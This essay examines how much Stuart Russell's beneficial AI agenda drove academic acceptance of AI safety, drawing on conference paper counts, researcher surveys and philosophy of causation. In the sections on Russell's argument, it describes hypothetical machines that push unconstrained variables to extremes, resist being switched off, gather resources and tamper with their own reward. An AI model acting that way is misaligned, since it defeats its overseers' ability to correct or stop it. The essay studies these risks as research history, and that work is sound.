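# How much the beneficial AI agenda caused academic acceptance of AI safety

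## The beneficial AI agenda and academic opinion before 2015

AI safety is research on preventing harm from capable AI systems that are misaligned (pursuing goals that people do not want), misused or out of control. Until about 2014, few university computer scientists worked on it, and many of them regarded worry about very capable machines as science fiction. Ten years later it was an ordinary subject at the leading machine learning conferences. One possible cause of this change is the beneficial AI agenda, the programme that Stuart Russell led from 2013. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. He argued that AI research had so far aimed only at making machines more capable, and that it should aim at making them reliably good for people.

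It is hard to tell how much of the change the agenda caused, because so much else happened in the same few years. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), a history of the field, names two other things that drew in talent and money: *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and deep learning, the neural-network technique behind most progress in AI since 2012. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Russell's book *Human Compatible* mattered partly as proof that top scientists now took the subject seriously, but Bostrom's book had filled that role before it. Other possible causes are philanthropic money, a 2016 paper on concrete problems in AI safety, the safety teams at industry laboratories and the arrival of large language models. Russell was involved in only some of these, which makes it hard to divide the credit.

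### Russell's argument

Russell's "standard model" of AI is one in which people supply an objective and the machine works out which actions will best achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) points out that other disciplines work the same way, with control theorists minimising a cost function and economists maximising utility. People can specify the objective completely when a machine works in a laboratory or plays Go, but almost never when it acts in the wider world. A capable machine then achieves the objective they gave it, which is not what they want.

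Russell gave the reason in a comment of late 2014, reproduced in the charity evaluator GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). If a system optimises an objective that depends on only some of the variables in an outcome, it will often push the others to extreme values, because the objective does not penalise this. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be terrible. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In an interview, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he gave the example of a household robot that puts the cat in the oven because the children are hungry and the fridge is empty.

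Greater capability makes this worse. A more capable machine finds more extreme solutions. It also has reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because it needs both to finish its task, so people who notice the mistake may be unable to correct it. The machine need not be conscious or malicious for the argument to hold.

The argument requires the machine to be an agent of very broad scope, one that models the world and picks actions by their consequences. GiveWell listed this among its reasons for doubt. Useful systems that only analyse or advise might come first and change the situation, and a machine with a bad objective might tamper with its own reward signal and do no further harm. GiveWell still judged the risk plausible enough to prepare for.

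Others had made the argument before Russell. In a set of slides, Russell (2017) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In the 2000s, Bostrom, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), all worked out versions of it, and Burden and colleagues place the move from speculation to decision theory in that decade. So if Russell's statement of the problem had an effect that theirs did not, the content of the argument can explain only part of that effect.

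### The remedy

The proposed solution was more distinctively Russell's. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, it came to him one winter evening in 2014 on the Paris Metro, while he was on his way to choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. He reasoned that no one could write down an objective that captured the value of such a moment, so a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences instead of a fixed objective. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

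The learning part builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the score that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a score and looks for behaviour that raises it. In Russell's example in Quanta Magazine, a robot watches its owner stumble out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine, add hot water and milk, and become happy. The robot should conclude that coffee is part of what this person values in the morning.

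In an assistance game, a machine both observes a person and acts to help them. The two players are scored by the same measure, which is how well the outcome satisfies the person's preferences. Only the person knows these preferences, perhaps imperfectly, so the machine uses the person's behavior as evidence of them. The machine has reason to ask before acting when it is unsure, and the person has reason to teach it. The coffee robot's goal is for its owner to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

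A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell explained to a general audience how a machine that is uncertain about what people want can reason differently. It can conclude that a person would switch it off only if it were doing something wrong, and since it does not want to do wrong, it should let them. This incentive depends on how uncertain the machine is, so a machine that has become sure of what people want, rightly or wrongly, no longer has it.

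Learning values from human behavior is difficult because people disagree with one another and act against their own values. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford and an adviser to GiveWell, warned that the second problem could make naive attempts to learn values from human actions go wrong. Russell told Quanta Magazine that the phrase "provably aligned" with human values was "deliberately provocative", and that machines might never learn some parts of human values. He hoped for a proof that a machine that got the basics right could not be very harmful.

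### The parts of the agenda

Russell was interested in the question long before the agenda existed. The first edition of the textbook, in the mid-1990s, had a section headed "What if we do succeed?" In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture". He recalled in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) that the workshop had left him with the impression that most people in the field did not care to think about the long-term effects of major advances.

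The public campaign began on 9 August 2013 in Beijing, when Russell organised and chaired a panel at IJCAI, which the Future of Humanity Institute (2013), Bostrom's group at Oxford, described as the main international gathering of AI researchers. In his slides (Russell, *The Future of AI*), he called success the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last". He closed by asking whether there are technical or societal solutions and what the field should do now, but the slides offer no remedy. One of the panellists, Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, would have called the topic AI ethics, but Russell resisted the label. That fits his later approach of presenting the problem as a technical one within AI.

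In the spring of 2014, Russell wrote a newspaper article with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". They added, in a passage that the blogger Wei quotes in *We should take Skynet seriously*, that little serious research was being done outside a few small non-profit institutes. Russell later wrote on the discussion site Edge about value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what people want. He recommended inverse reinforcement learning as a research direction, and gave the near-term reason that domestic robots and self-driving cars would also need a good deal of the human value system.

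The open letter followed in January 2015, at the time of a conference in Puerto Rico. Russell drafted it and was the first to sign. AI Magazine, the journal of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with nearly 7,000 signatures by press time. The signatories recommend research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They do not assert that AI endangers humanity. Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark raise that possibility in a longer document attached to the letter under the same title, as one item among many, alongside labour economics, law and computer security.

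| Date | Part of the agenda | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | Beijing panel, newspaper article, comments on Edge | One person's advocacy |
| January 2015 | Open letter | Advocacy, with an institution (the Future of Life Institute) behind it |
| January 2015 | Research priorities document | Ideas |
| 2016 | Paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the first published form of the assistance game | Idea |
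| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), Berkeley | Institution |
| 2019 | *Human Compatible* | Advocacy and ideas, for general readers |
| 2021 | Fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook | Ideas, through an established channel |

The Future of Life Institute reported that CHAI, which Russell founded with money from Open Philanthropy, took the value alignment problem as one of its main research topics. Earlier editions of the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig of Google defined AI by the standard model and discussed risk in a separate section. In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig drop the assumption that a machine knows its objective fully, and they treat assistance games as technical material. More than 1,500 universities have used some edition of the book.

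The last column of the table matters because ideas, centres and advocacy have their effects in different ways. People can adopt an idea without knowing whose it was, and someone else might have had it a year later. A centre trains students and fills posts, so there are records of its influence. The effect of advocacy depends on who is speaking, and Russell's depended on his eminence as an AI researcher. The agenda could therefore have done a great deal for the acceptance of AI safety with hardly anyone adopting the assistance game, or the assistance game could have been widely adopted with little effect on acceptance.

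### What researchers thought before 2015

In February 2014 Russell told GiveWell why he thought AI researchers paid so little attention to long-term risk. The subject had for years belonged to science fiction and to a fringe that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Researchers deeply invested in the benefits of AI sometimes heard talk of risk as a technophobic attack on the field. Most researchers had nearer problems to work on, and no single international body spoke for the field on such matters. He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for studying the question. He proposed developing one by sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two. He expected publication and the first useful results to take a few years, and thought government money was unlikely to come sooner.

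This diagnosis came from someone who wanted to change the situation, but other senior researchers supported much of it. Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014) that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He worried more about computer viruses and privacy. He thought researchers should give questions about advanced AI at least a little thought, but he saw little focused discussion of them.

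Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who was president of AAAI by the time of the open letter, was more encouraging in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014). He saw no evidence that runaway self-improvement was likely, partly because learning systems of the day filled their memory and stopped; one he had worked on could run for about a week. But he described research on keeping autonomous systems within limits as a legitimate subject of study. Funding agencies were less interested in it than academics were, and he expected grants to draw more academics in. So the field already tolerated some safety research in 2014, but it mostly did not study how to control machines far more capable than those it had.

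The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a press account that portrays him as exasperated with the warnings of Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but it disputes the picture that account gives. Ng almost certainly knew the technical side, since he and Russell had published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning together in 2000.

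The early views of Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three leading figures in deep learning, are harder to determine. All three were among the first signatories of the open letter. But Mitchell also signed it, less than a year after telling GiveWell that the risk was decades off, and nothing in its wording conflicted with that view. GiveWell said it could not tell how many signatories meant to endorse work on loss of control. Later evidence suggests that LeCun, Hinton and Bengio did not yet see loss of control as a pressing problem. Hinton said in 2023 that until recently he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, Bengio became a prominent voice of concern only that year, and LeCun has continued to dispute the danger.

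Critics who argued the point in public often addressed a different claim. The longest exchange was on Edge in November 2014. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called the fear of AI a mythology with the structure of a religion. He asked readers to imagine cheap home-printed drones that kill people, and said it would make no difference whether teenagers or an algorithm directed them, since the harm comes from the drone. This is a fair point about drones, but it doesn't address Russell's case, in which a machine with a badly chosen objective does damage through the ordinary infrastructure people have connected it to. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), MIRI complained that some participants had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book.

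GiveWell's report of August 2015, which grew into the grant-making of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is the nearest thing to a contemporary survey of this debate. Its staff began by asking why the arguments "hadn't seemed to get much engagement from mainstream computer scientists". They approached senior researchers, looked for sophisticated arguments that the risk was not worth preparing for, and found the Edge discussion representative and largely unconvincing. GiveWell concluded that mainstream computer science had given the subject limited attention before the open letter, and that very little of the existing work came from people with real expertise in machine learning. GiveWell was looking for neglected causes and called its own report shallow, so its judgement of the arguments is weak evidence. However, Russell and Mitchell, who disagreed about the risk, had both told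 GiveWell that the subject had received little attention.

Opinion among AI researchers was already changing, however. Bart Selman of Cornell University had co-chaired a AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, he recalls that the panel saw no great urgency and that AI researchers had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. He reports that sentiment had since changed among "a good fraction" of them, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. Selman later became one of CHAI's principal investigators, so he had no evident motive to play down Russell's part. Russell had made a similar point to GiveWell in February 2014, saying that the case for putting the question off was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier because progress had sped up.

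## What academic acceptance means and when it happened

Selman reported that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, but sentiment can change without anyone publishing a paper on AI safety or hiring someone to work on it. People who say that universities have accepted AI safety may mean any of four things, which did not all happen at the same time.

*Toleration* means that a university researcher can work on AI safety, or speak about it in public, without losing standing among colleagues. *Publication* means that leading general conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI accept papers on it in some number. *Posts and programmes* means that universities hire people to work on it, teach it and set up centres for it. *Agreement* means that researchers outside the field agree with those inside it that the problem is real, important and deserving of work now.

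Any one of these can exist without another. Dietterich's position in 2014 was toleration without agreement, since he accepted some safety research as legitimate but was not persuaded that runaway self-improvement was likely. Berkeley opened CHAI in 2016, so by then the subject had posts and a programme at one leading university. Yet *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) found that in the same year 63% of the machine learning researchers who answered thought Russell's problem less valuable to work on than other problems in the field. Publication does not require agreement either. Safety papers were common at the main conferences by 2025, when *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reported that 43% of a sample of AI experts thought catastrophic risks from AI were overstated.

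Toleration is hard to date because there is little evidence of it besides testimony. New university posts are also an imprecise guide to timing, because universities create them slowly and for mixed reasons. Publication and agreement are easier to date, because several groups have counted papers or surveyed conference authors.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) has the most useful yearly count, although Silva made it to show that research on harm to Black communities had not followed safety research into the main conferences. The count covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, three cover language processing, and three cover ethics and society.

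A language model read the title and abstract of every paper and put it into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It classed borderline papers as safety or ethics, because a later step could remove papers but not restore them. This left 3,172 candidate safety papers. A second, more detailed pass scored how central the safety concern was to each paper and dropped those in which it was a side note, leaving 2,182.

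This report defines safety narrowly as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper on making an ordinary image classifier more robust belongs in the reliability class.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
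| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The conferences nearly tripled in size over these years, so safety's share of papers is a better guide than the number of safety papers. The share rose about thirteenfold, while the number rose 38-fold. About 85% of all the safety papers appeared in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 safety also overtook ethics, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. About 97% of the safety papers were at the seven general and language conferences, not the specialist ethics conferences, and reviewers at those seven have no particular reason to favour the subject.

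Silva checked the language model's sorting by running a model from a different company on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep or drop a paper. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety was central, but corrected for chance this agreement was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the study's authors then judged the disputed cases by hand, and agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases on centrality but only 12 of 30 on the initial screening. All 18 screening mistakes were papers the model should have dropped. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but such mistakes could create a thirteenfold rise only if they multiplied from year to year, and the looser count from the first pass follows the same curve.

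A more serious limitation is that the count starts in 2020, seven years after Russell's Beijing panel. Safety's share that year was only about one paper in 200, so unless the share had fallen before then, any growth set off by the open letter and CHAI had brought it no higher than that. The early growth could still have been important. If these conferences had published two safety papers in 2013, the rise to 34 by 2020 would have been seventeenfold, and the researchers who wrote those 34 would have trained and advised many of the later authors. The count does not show whether that happened.

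The count also leaves out workshops, journals and preprints. This is the right choice for measuring publication in mainstream venues, but it understates how much research existed. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) noted in *AI safety* that much interesting work in the area never reached a peer-reviewed outlet, that some of it appeared only in blog posts and their comments, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work.

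### Why wider definitions give an earlier date

Other counts date the rise much earlier. Juric and colleagues searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 and found a significant increase from 2015, the year of the open letter. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found growth from 2016. These dates could support crediting the beneficial AI agenda with the rise.

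Most of the papers these researchers counted, however, have little to do with Russell's argument. Juric and colleagues included ethics, policy, fairness, privacy and explainability alongside value alignment, and explainability contributed the most to the growth. The most frequent keywords in their collection include decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms, and the journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Value alignment was growing too, but it was still one of the smaller topics.

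Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for papers on AI or machine learning whose title, abstract or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and kept those that stated a need for safe AI. The largest group of these papers deals with noise and outliers, for example with classifiers that do badly when some of their training labels are wrong. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute part of the growth since 2016 to the spread of deep learning. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, just before the steepest part of the rise in the narrow count.

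Which papers count as safety research depends on the definition, even over the same years. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and then a language model to find safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They counted 2,874 papers purely on safety, which is fairly close to Silva's 2,182, but when Silva matched the two collections by title, only 27% of the papers in their safety category counted as safety under the narrow definition. Another 31% belonged with reliability and explanation, and 32% were general machine learning papers that used safety vocabulary in some other sense.

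Research on making neural networks robust and explainable grew from about the mid-2010s, as companies began using these networks. Research on controlling highly capable systems became common at the main conferences only in 2024. A wide definition of AI safety mostly covers the earlier rise, while a narrow one mostly covers the later rise.

There is a case for each definition. The 2015 research priorities document covered a wide range of topics, so the wide counts fit the agenda. But few academics in 2014 thought it disreputable to study noisy labels. Many did avoid studying how to control machines far more capable than the ones they had, and the narrow count comes closer to measuring acceptance of that work.

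### The relabelling objection

A sceptic can go further and say that universities never accepted AI safety, and only gave the name to work they were already doing. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh supply much of the evidence for this view, although they use it to argue for defining the field broadly. They group terms from the papers they reviewed into clusters and liken most of these to an older discipline. They compare safe reinforcement learning to control theory, robust classification to reliability engineering, and defence against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model) to cybersecurity. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety practices of earlier technologies.

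The narrow count has this problem too. Under Silva's rules, adversarial robustness counts as reliability when the model is a narrow vision system and as safety when it is a large language model. A researcher who worked on fooling image classifiers in 2019 and chatbots in 2024 would therefore have entered the safety count while doing the same kind of work. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, counts as safety whenever it gives general insight, even if the work uses a toy model.

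If all the papers on interpretability, related topics, and attacks and defences were old work under a new name, relabelling would account for a large share of the narrow count, around 60%. That would still leave 854 of the 2,182 papers from 2020 to 2025, on subjects such as training models to behave as people intend and supervising models that are hard to check. Removing only interpretability and related work, which made up 56% of the count in 2020 and about a third in 2025, leaves some 15 papers in 2020 and about 865 in 2025, a rise from 0.2% of accepted papers to 4.3%.

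The relabelling objection weakens the claim that many more academics are working on the danger Russell described, but it supports the claim that they can now do so without embarrassment. In 2014, when the subject still had the poor reputation that Russell described to GiveWell, a specialist in robust classifiers had nothing to gain from calling the work AI safety, and perhaps something to lose. If such specialists now choose the name freely, the name's standing has improved, even where the research has not changed.

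### What conference authors said about Russell's argument

The evidence on agreement is unusually direct because three surveys of conference authors included the same excerpt from Russell's late 2014 comment about a machine that pushes unconstrained variables to extreme values. Respondents said whether the excerpt pointed at an important problem and, compared with other problems in AI, how valuable it was to work on at the time and how hard it was.

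In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues put these questions to people who had published at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) or ICML in 2015. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put almost identical questions to people who had published at the same two conferences, in the summer of 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), extended the survey to six conferences and journals in October 2023. All three surveys also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), asked this too in a separate survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019, but defined safety differently.

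| Fieldwork | Survey | Responses (rate) | Top two answers on the importance of Russell's problem | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 352 (21%) | 39% | 47% |
| September–October 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 524 (17%) | – | 68% |
| June–August 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 (17%) | 58% | 69% |
| October 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2,778 (15%) | 54% | 70% |

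In 2016, only 11% of respondents said that Russell's passage described no real problem, and another 19% said the problem was real but unimportant. By 2022 these shares had fallen to 4% and 14%, and the share who placed it among the most important problems in the field had risen from 5% to 21%. That last share then fell to 13% in 2023. The published table for 2016 gives the second-highest answer as "an important problem", while the later surveys give it as "a very important problem". If the wording changed, the rise is larger than it looks, since fewer people should be willing to choose the stronger phrase.

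The fall from 58% to 54% may be chance. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and comparable questions in 2016 drew between 213 and 232 answers, few enough to make a percentage uncertain by about six points in either direction. The samples in 2022 and 2023 were larger, but chance could still produce a four-point gap. It is much harder for chance to explain the gap of fifteen points or more between 2016 and the later surveys.

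The 2016 figure for priority is 47% when added up from the original table, 48% in the text beside it, and 49% in AI Impacts' later account, but these differences don't affect the comparison. The share who wanted "much more" priority also rose, from 12% in 2016 to 33% in 2022.

The 2019 figure needs more care because it is the only one that dates the change to before 2020. In 2016, Grace and colleagues defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and gave research on long-term existential risk as an example. Zhang and colleagues described it in 2019 as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which is easier to support. They warn that the difference in definitions may have driven the increase. But AI Impacts returned to the 2016 definition in 2022 and got 69%, almost the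 same as the 2019 result. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a version with an added example about reducing bias, and it made no significant difference. That change in wording was smaller than the one in 2019, but the result suggests that answers to this question are not very sensitive to wording. The most likely reading is that most of the change in opinion came before the end of 2019. It almost certainly came before August 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT.

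### How much the surveys can bear

Between 79% and 85% of the people contacted did not reply. The invitations in 2016 did not mention the subject, and those in 2023 described it only vaguely, which should have limited how much people with strong views were overrepresented. Those who replied in 2016 were more junior than those who did not, with an average of 8.6 years in the field compared with 11.1, and about 2,700 citations compared with 4,500. Zhang and colleagues also found that less-cited researchers were more likely to reply. The surveys may therefore represent the senior academics who decide on appointments less well than the people who hope to be appointed.

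The Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Bostrom's institute at Oxford supported the 2016 survey, and Open Philanthropy also helped fund the 2019 one. These organisations wanted AI safety to succeed. Their support does not make the answers false, but the question was presented in a way that favoured agreement. Respondents read an argument for concern attributed to Russell, co-author of the standard textbook, with no counterargument, and some may have deferred to him. This would raise agreement in every year. It would not by itself make agreement increase over time unless Russell became more influential on this subject, which would itself be an effect of the agenda.

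The surveys also can't distinguish researchers who changed their minds from newcomers who already held different views. In 2016, an attempt to reach every recent author at the two conferences yielded 1,634 contacts. In 2022, a random half of the authors yielded about 4,271, so the population had grown roughly fivefold. Many of the researchers in the 2022 population were students, or not yet students, when Russell gave his first talks on the subject.

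Researchers could also agree that a problem was important without thinking they should work on it. In 2016, just 8% thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems, while 63% thought it was less valuable. By 2022, the figures were 27% and 40%. In 2023, respondents still did not generally rate it as more valuable than other problems, although 57% thought it was harder. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that researchers considered it less important for companies and governments to manage value alignment than the American public did. Respondents can say that society should give safety more priority without giving anything up themselves, so their answers about the value of the work are probably the better guide to how they would spend their own time.

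Field's survey shows that researchers can agree that AI risk deserves concern while knowing little about the ideas behind it. He approached 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Of those, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 33% had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name, and 63% were equally unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the usual name for the step in Russell's argument about self-preservation and resources. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such terms. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but people who doubt the danger may see no reason to read about it.

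The sample is small, and it includes safety researchers from a fellowship programme, who presumably knew the terms and raised the average. But 41% of the same experts knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning courses, so the alignment problem was fairly well known by comparison. People can also know an idea without knowing its technical name, for example from Russell's story about the machine that resists being switched off.

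### Opinion moved before publication

Researchers' expectations of when powerful AI would arrive do not explain the rise in support for safety research, because the two changed at different times. In 2016 the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, although support for safety research had risen by about 20 points. Then, as Grace and colleagues report, the date moved up to 2047 within a single year, while support rose by one point. That one-point rise may understate the change in opinion, because support had less room to rise by then, and because the question was whether safety research should have *more* priority than at present, which was a higher bar as the field grew.

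Greater fear does not seem to explain why the typical conference author came to think better of safety research. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The change in opinion fits the idea that the research had become more respectable. It also fits the more ordinary possibility that deployed systems had started to fail in visible ways, since these surveys defined safety research broadly enough to cover such failures.

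Publication in the narrow sense grew later than support for safety. In autumn 2019, 68% of respondents wanted safety to have more priority. That survey also found that 15% were very familiar with the subject, which the questionnaire explained as having worked on it, and only 3% had never heard of it. But the narrow count found just 34 safety papers for 2020, and the share was still only 1.5% in 2023. It more than quadrupled by 2025, after large language models had come into general use. The last of the surveys, by contrast, had found opinion about the same as a year earlier.

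Some delay between opinion and publication is normal. A professor who became interested in 2017 might take on a doctoral student in 2018, and the student's best papers might appear in 2023. But such a delay would normally produce a gradual rise, and the actual rise was abrupt. Something new seems to have made the research possible or attractive for people who had been willing to approve of it for years. Their earlier approval may still have mattered, because papers need reviewers who regard the subject as legitimate, and there were many more such reviewers in 2024 than ten years earlier.

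The change in opinion and the surge in papers may therefore have different causes. Whatever changed opinion acted mostly between 2016 and 2022, and probably before 2020. Several possible influences were present at once in those years: Russell's campaign, Bostrom's book, the new philanthropic money and the first safety teams in industry. The cause of the surge in papers acted mainly after 2022, when most of the beneficial AI agenda was already in place.

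## What it means to say the agenda caused acceptance

The agenda came early enough to have helped cause both the change in opinion and the surge in papers. How much credit Russell deserves also depends on which meaning of "cause" we use, because some are much easier to satisfy than others.

The most familiar meaning is the but-for test. The philosopher Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, held that one actual event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. To apply this to the agenda, one imagines the years after 2013 without it, estimates how far universities would have accepted AI safety anyway, and subtracts that from what happened. The result is the agenda's counterfactual contribution. Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, writes the strength of a historical cause in the same way:

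strength = E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

Here E is the level of the effect, C₁ is the cause as it actually was, C₀ is whatever replaces it, and W is the background, which must be the same in both terms. Historians can observe only the first term, so they cannot know how strong the cause was without estimating the second.

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie 1965) gives a looser meaning. When investigators say that a short circuit caused a house fire, they mean that it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire. They know that the short circuit was not enough by itself, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler, and that the house could have caught fire another way, such as from an overturned oil stove. Mackie called this an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

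The agenda very probably meets this standard. It could not have filled conferences with safety papers without students, money and systems worth studying, and universities might have accepted AI safety in some other way. But Bostrom's book, the early grants and large language models probably meet the standard too. Mackie's definition is useful for identifying causes but not for ranking them.

Mackie also pointed out that a causal question is incomplete without a comparison. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now rather than earlier in life, but it cannot explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. Likewise, large language models may help explain why universities had accepted AI safety by 2025 but not by 2013. They cannot by themselves explain why safety grew faster than other topics in machine learning, since researchers on those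 topics had the same models to work with.

### When removing a cause changes nothing

Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at roughly the same time, so mathematicians would have had it even without one of them. Sempere (2019) observes in *Shapley values* that the but-for test therefore gives each of them a contribution of zero, although somebody clearly invented calculus. This is called overdetermination. Each of several causes was enough by itself, so removing any one of them changes nothing. Philosophers have not settled how to treat such cases. Mackie thought people would hesitate to say that either of two bullets caused a man's death if both went through his heart at once, and Lewis set symmetrical cases aside because he had no firm opinions about them.

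Opinions are much firmer when one cause produced the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. In an example that Mackie discusses, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but the head of their criminal organisation would have sent others if they had not. Smith and Jones still caused the crime. Lewis distinguishes the actual cause from the backup by a chain of events. The effect depends on some intermediate step, and that step depends on the actual cause, while no such chain runs from the backup. He therefore treated but-for dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary.

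The question about the agenda therefore has two parts: whether it caused acceptance, and how much later acceptance would have come without it. If Russell's talks persuaded many reviewers to take safety papers seriously, and other senior computer scientists would have persuaded them a little later, then Russell caused the change but his counterfactual contribution was small. One person can defend his importance by showing whom he persuaded, and another can dispute it by naming who else was available, without contradicting each other.

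Backups seem to be common in science. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) cites a list of some 150 independent duplicate discoveries and inventions that two colleagues had compiled by 1922. Many of the physicist Henry Cavendish's results remained unknown after his death, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts how other scientists rediscovered them. His case is close to an experiment because it shows what happened without his contribution.

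Wiener, Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already stated much of the argument, but Merton gives two reasons to be cautious about concluding that someone was bound to do what Russell did. First, historians know which scientists made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so they cannot tell whether losing a few people would have prevented the discovery. Second, scientists often overlook a new idea until somebody presents it again, so a repeated discovery may still be needed for the idea to be accepted. Most AI researchers had not taken up the argument about misspecified objectives by 2013, so it still needed to be presented again.

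Merton also thought that great scientists make a difference even though others would eventually have found what they found, because it would have taken a considerable number of others to do so. Something similar may be true of advocacy. If Russell had not spoken, perhaps no single person would have replaced him, but several people, such as a textbook author, a society president and a few well-placed deep learning researchers, might together have done so over a longer period.

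### Causes that bring an effect forward

If AI safety would probably have gained academic acceptance in 2022 without the agenda, rather than in 2019, a test that considers only whether acceptance happened will miss the agenda's effect. Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, gives the example of the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly, whose hanging caused his death even though he would have died eventually anyway. Lewis quotes an amendment that the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed in 1998, under which an event also depends on a cause if, without that cause, the event "would have occurred later". He then extends this to any difference in when or how the event occurs.

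Both extensions matter here because, without the agenda, acceptance might have come later or in another form. For example, universities might have treated the control of capable machines as a branch of computer security, with little interest in learning human preferences. But the wider definition also counts trivial influences as causes. Lewis concedes that a distant planet's gravity makes a minute difference to how a thrown rock breaks a bottle. He responds by comparing the sizes of the differences. By that standard, the agenda made a much bigger difference if acceptance would have come three years later without it than if it would have come three weeks later.

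The size of a contribution measured this way also depends on the year chosen. Suppose that without the agenda, support for safety research would not have reached its 2019 level until 2022. The agenda's contribution would have looked large in 2019 but might have looked like nothing by 2023, because other causes would have closed the gap. The agenda would still have given the field three extra years to train students and publish papers, and those papers could have affected what researchers did when language models arrived.

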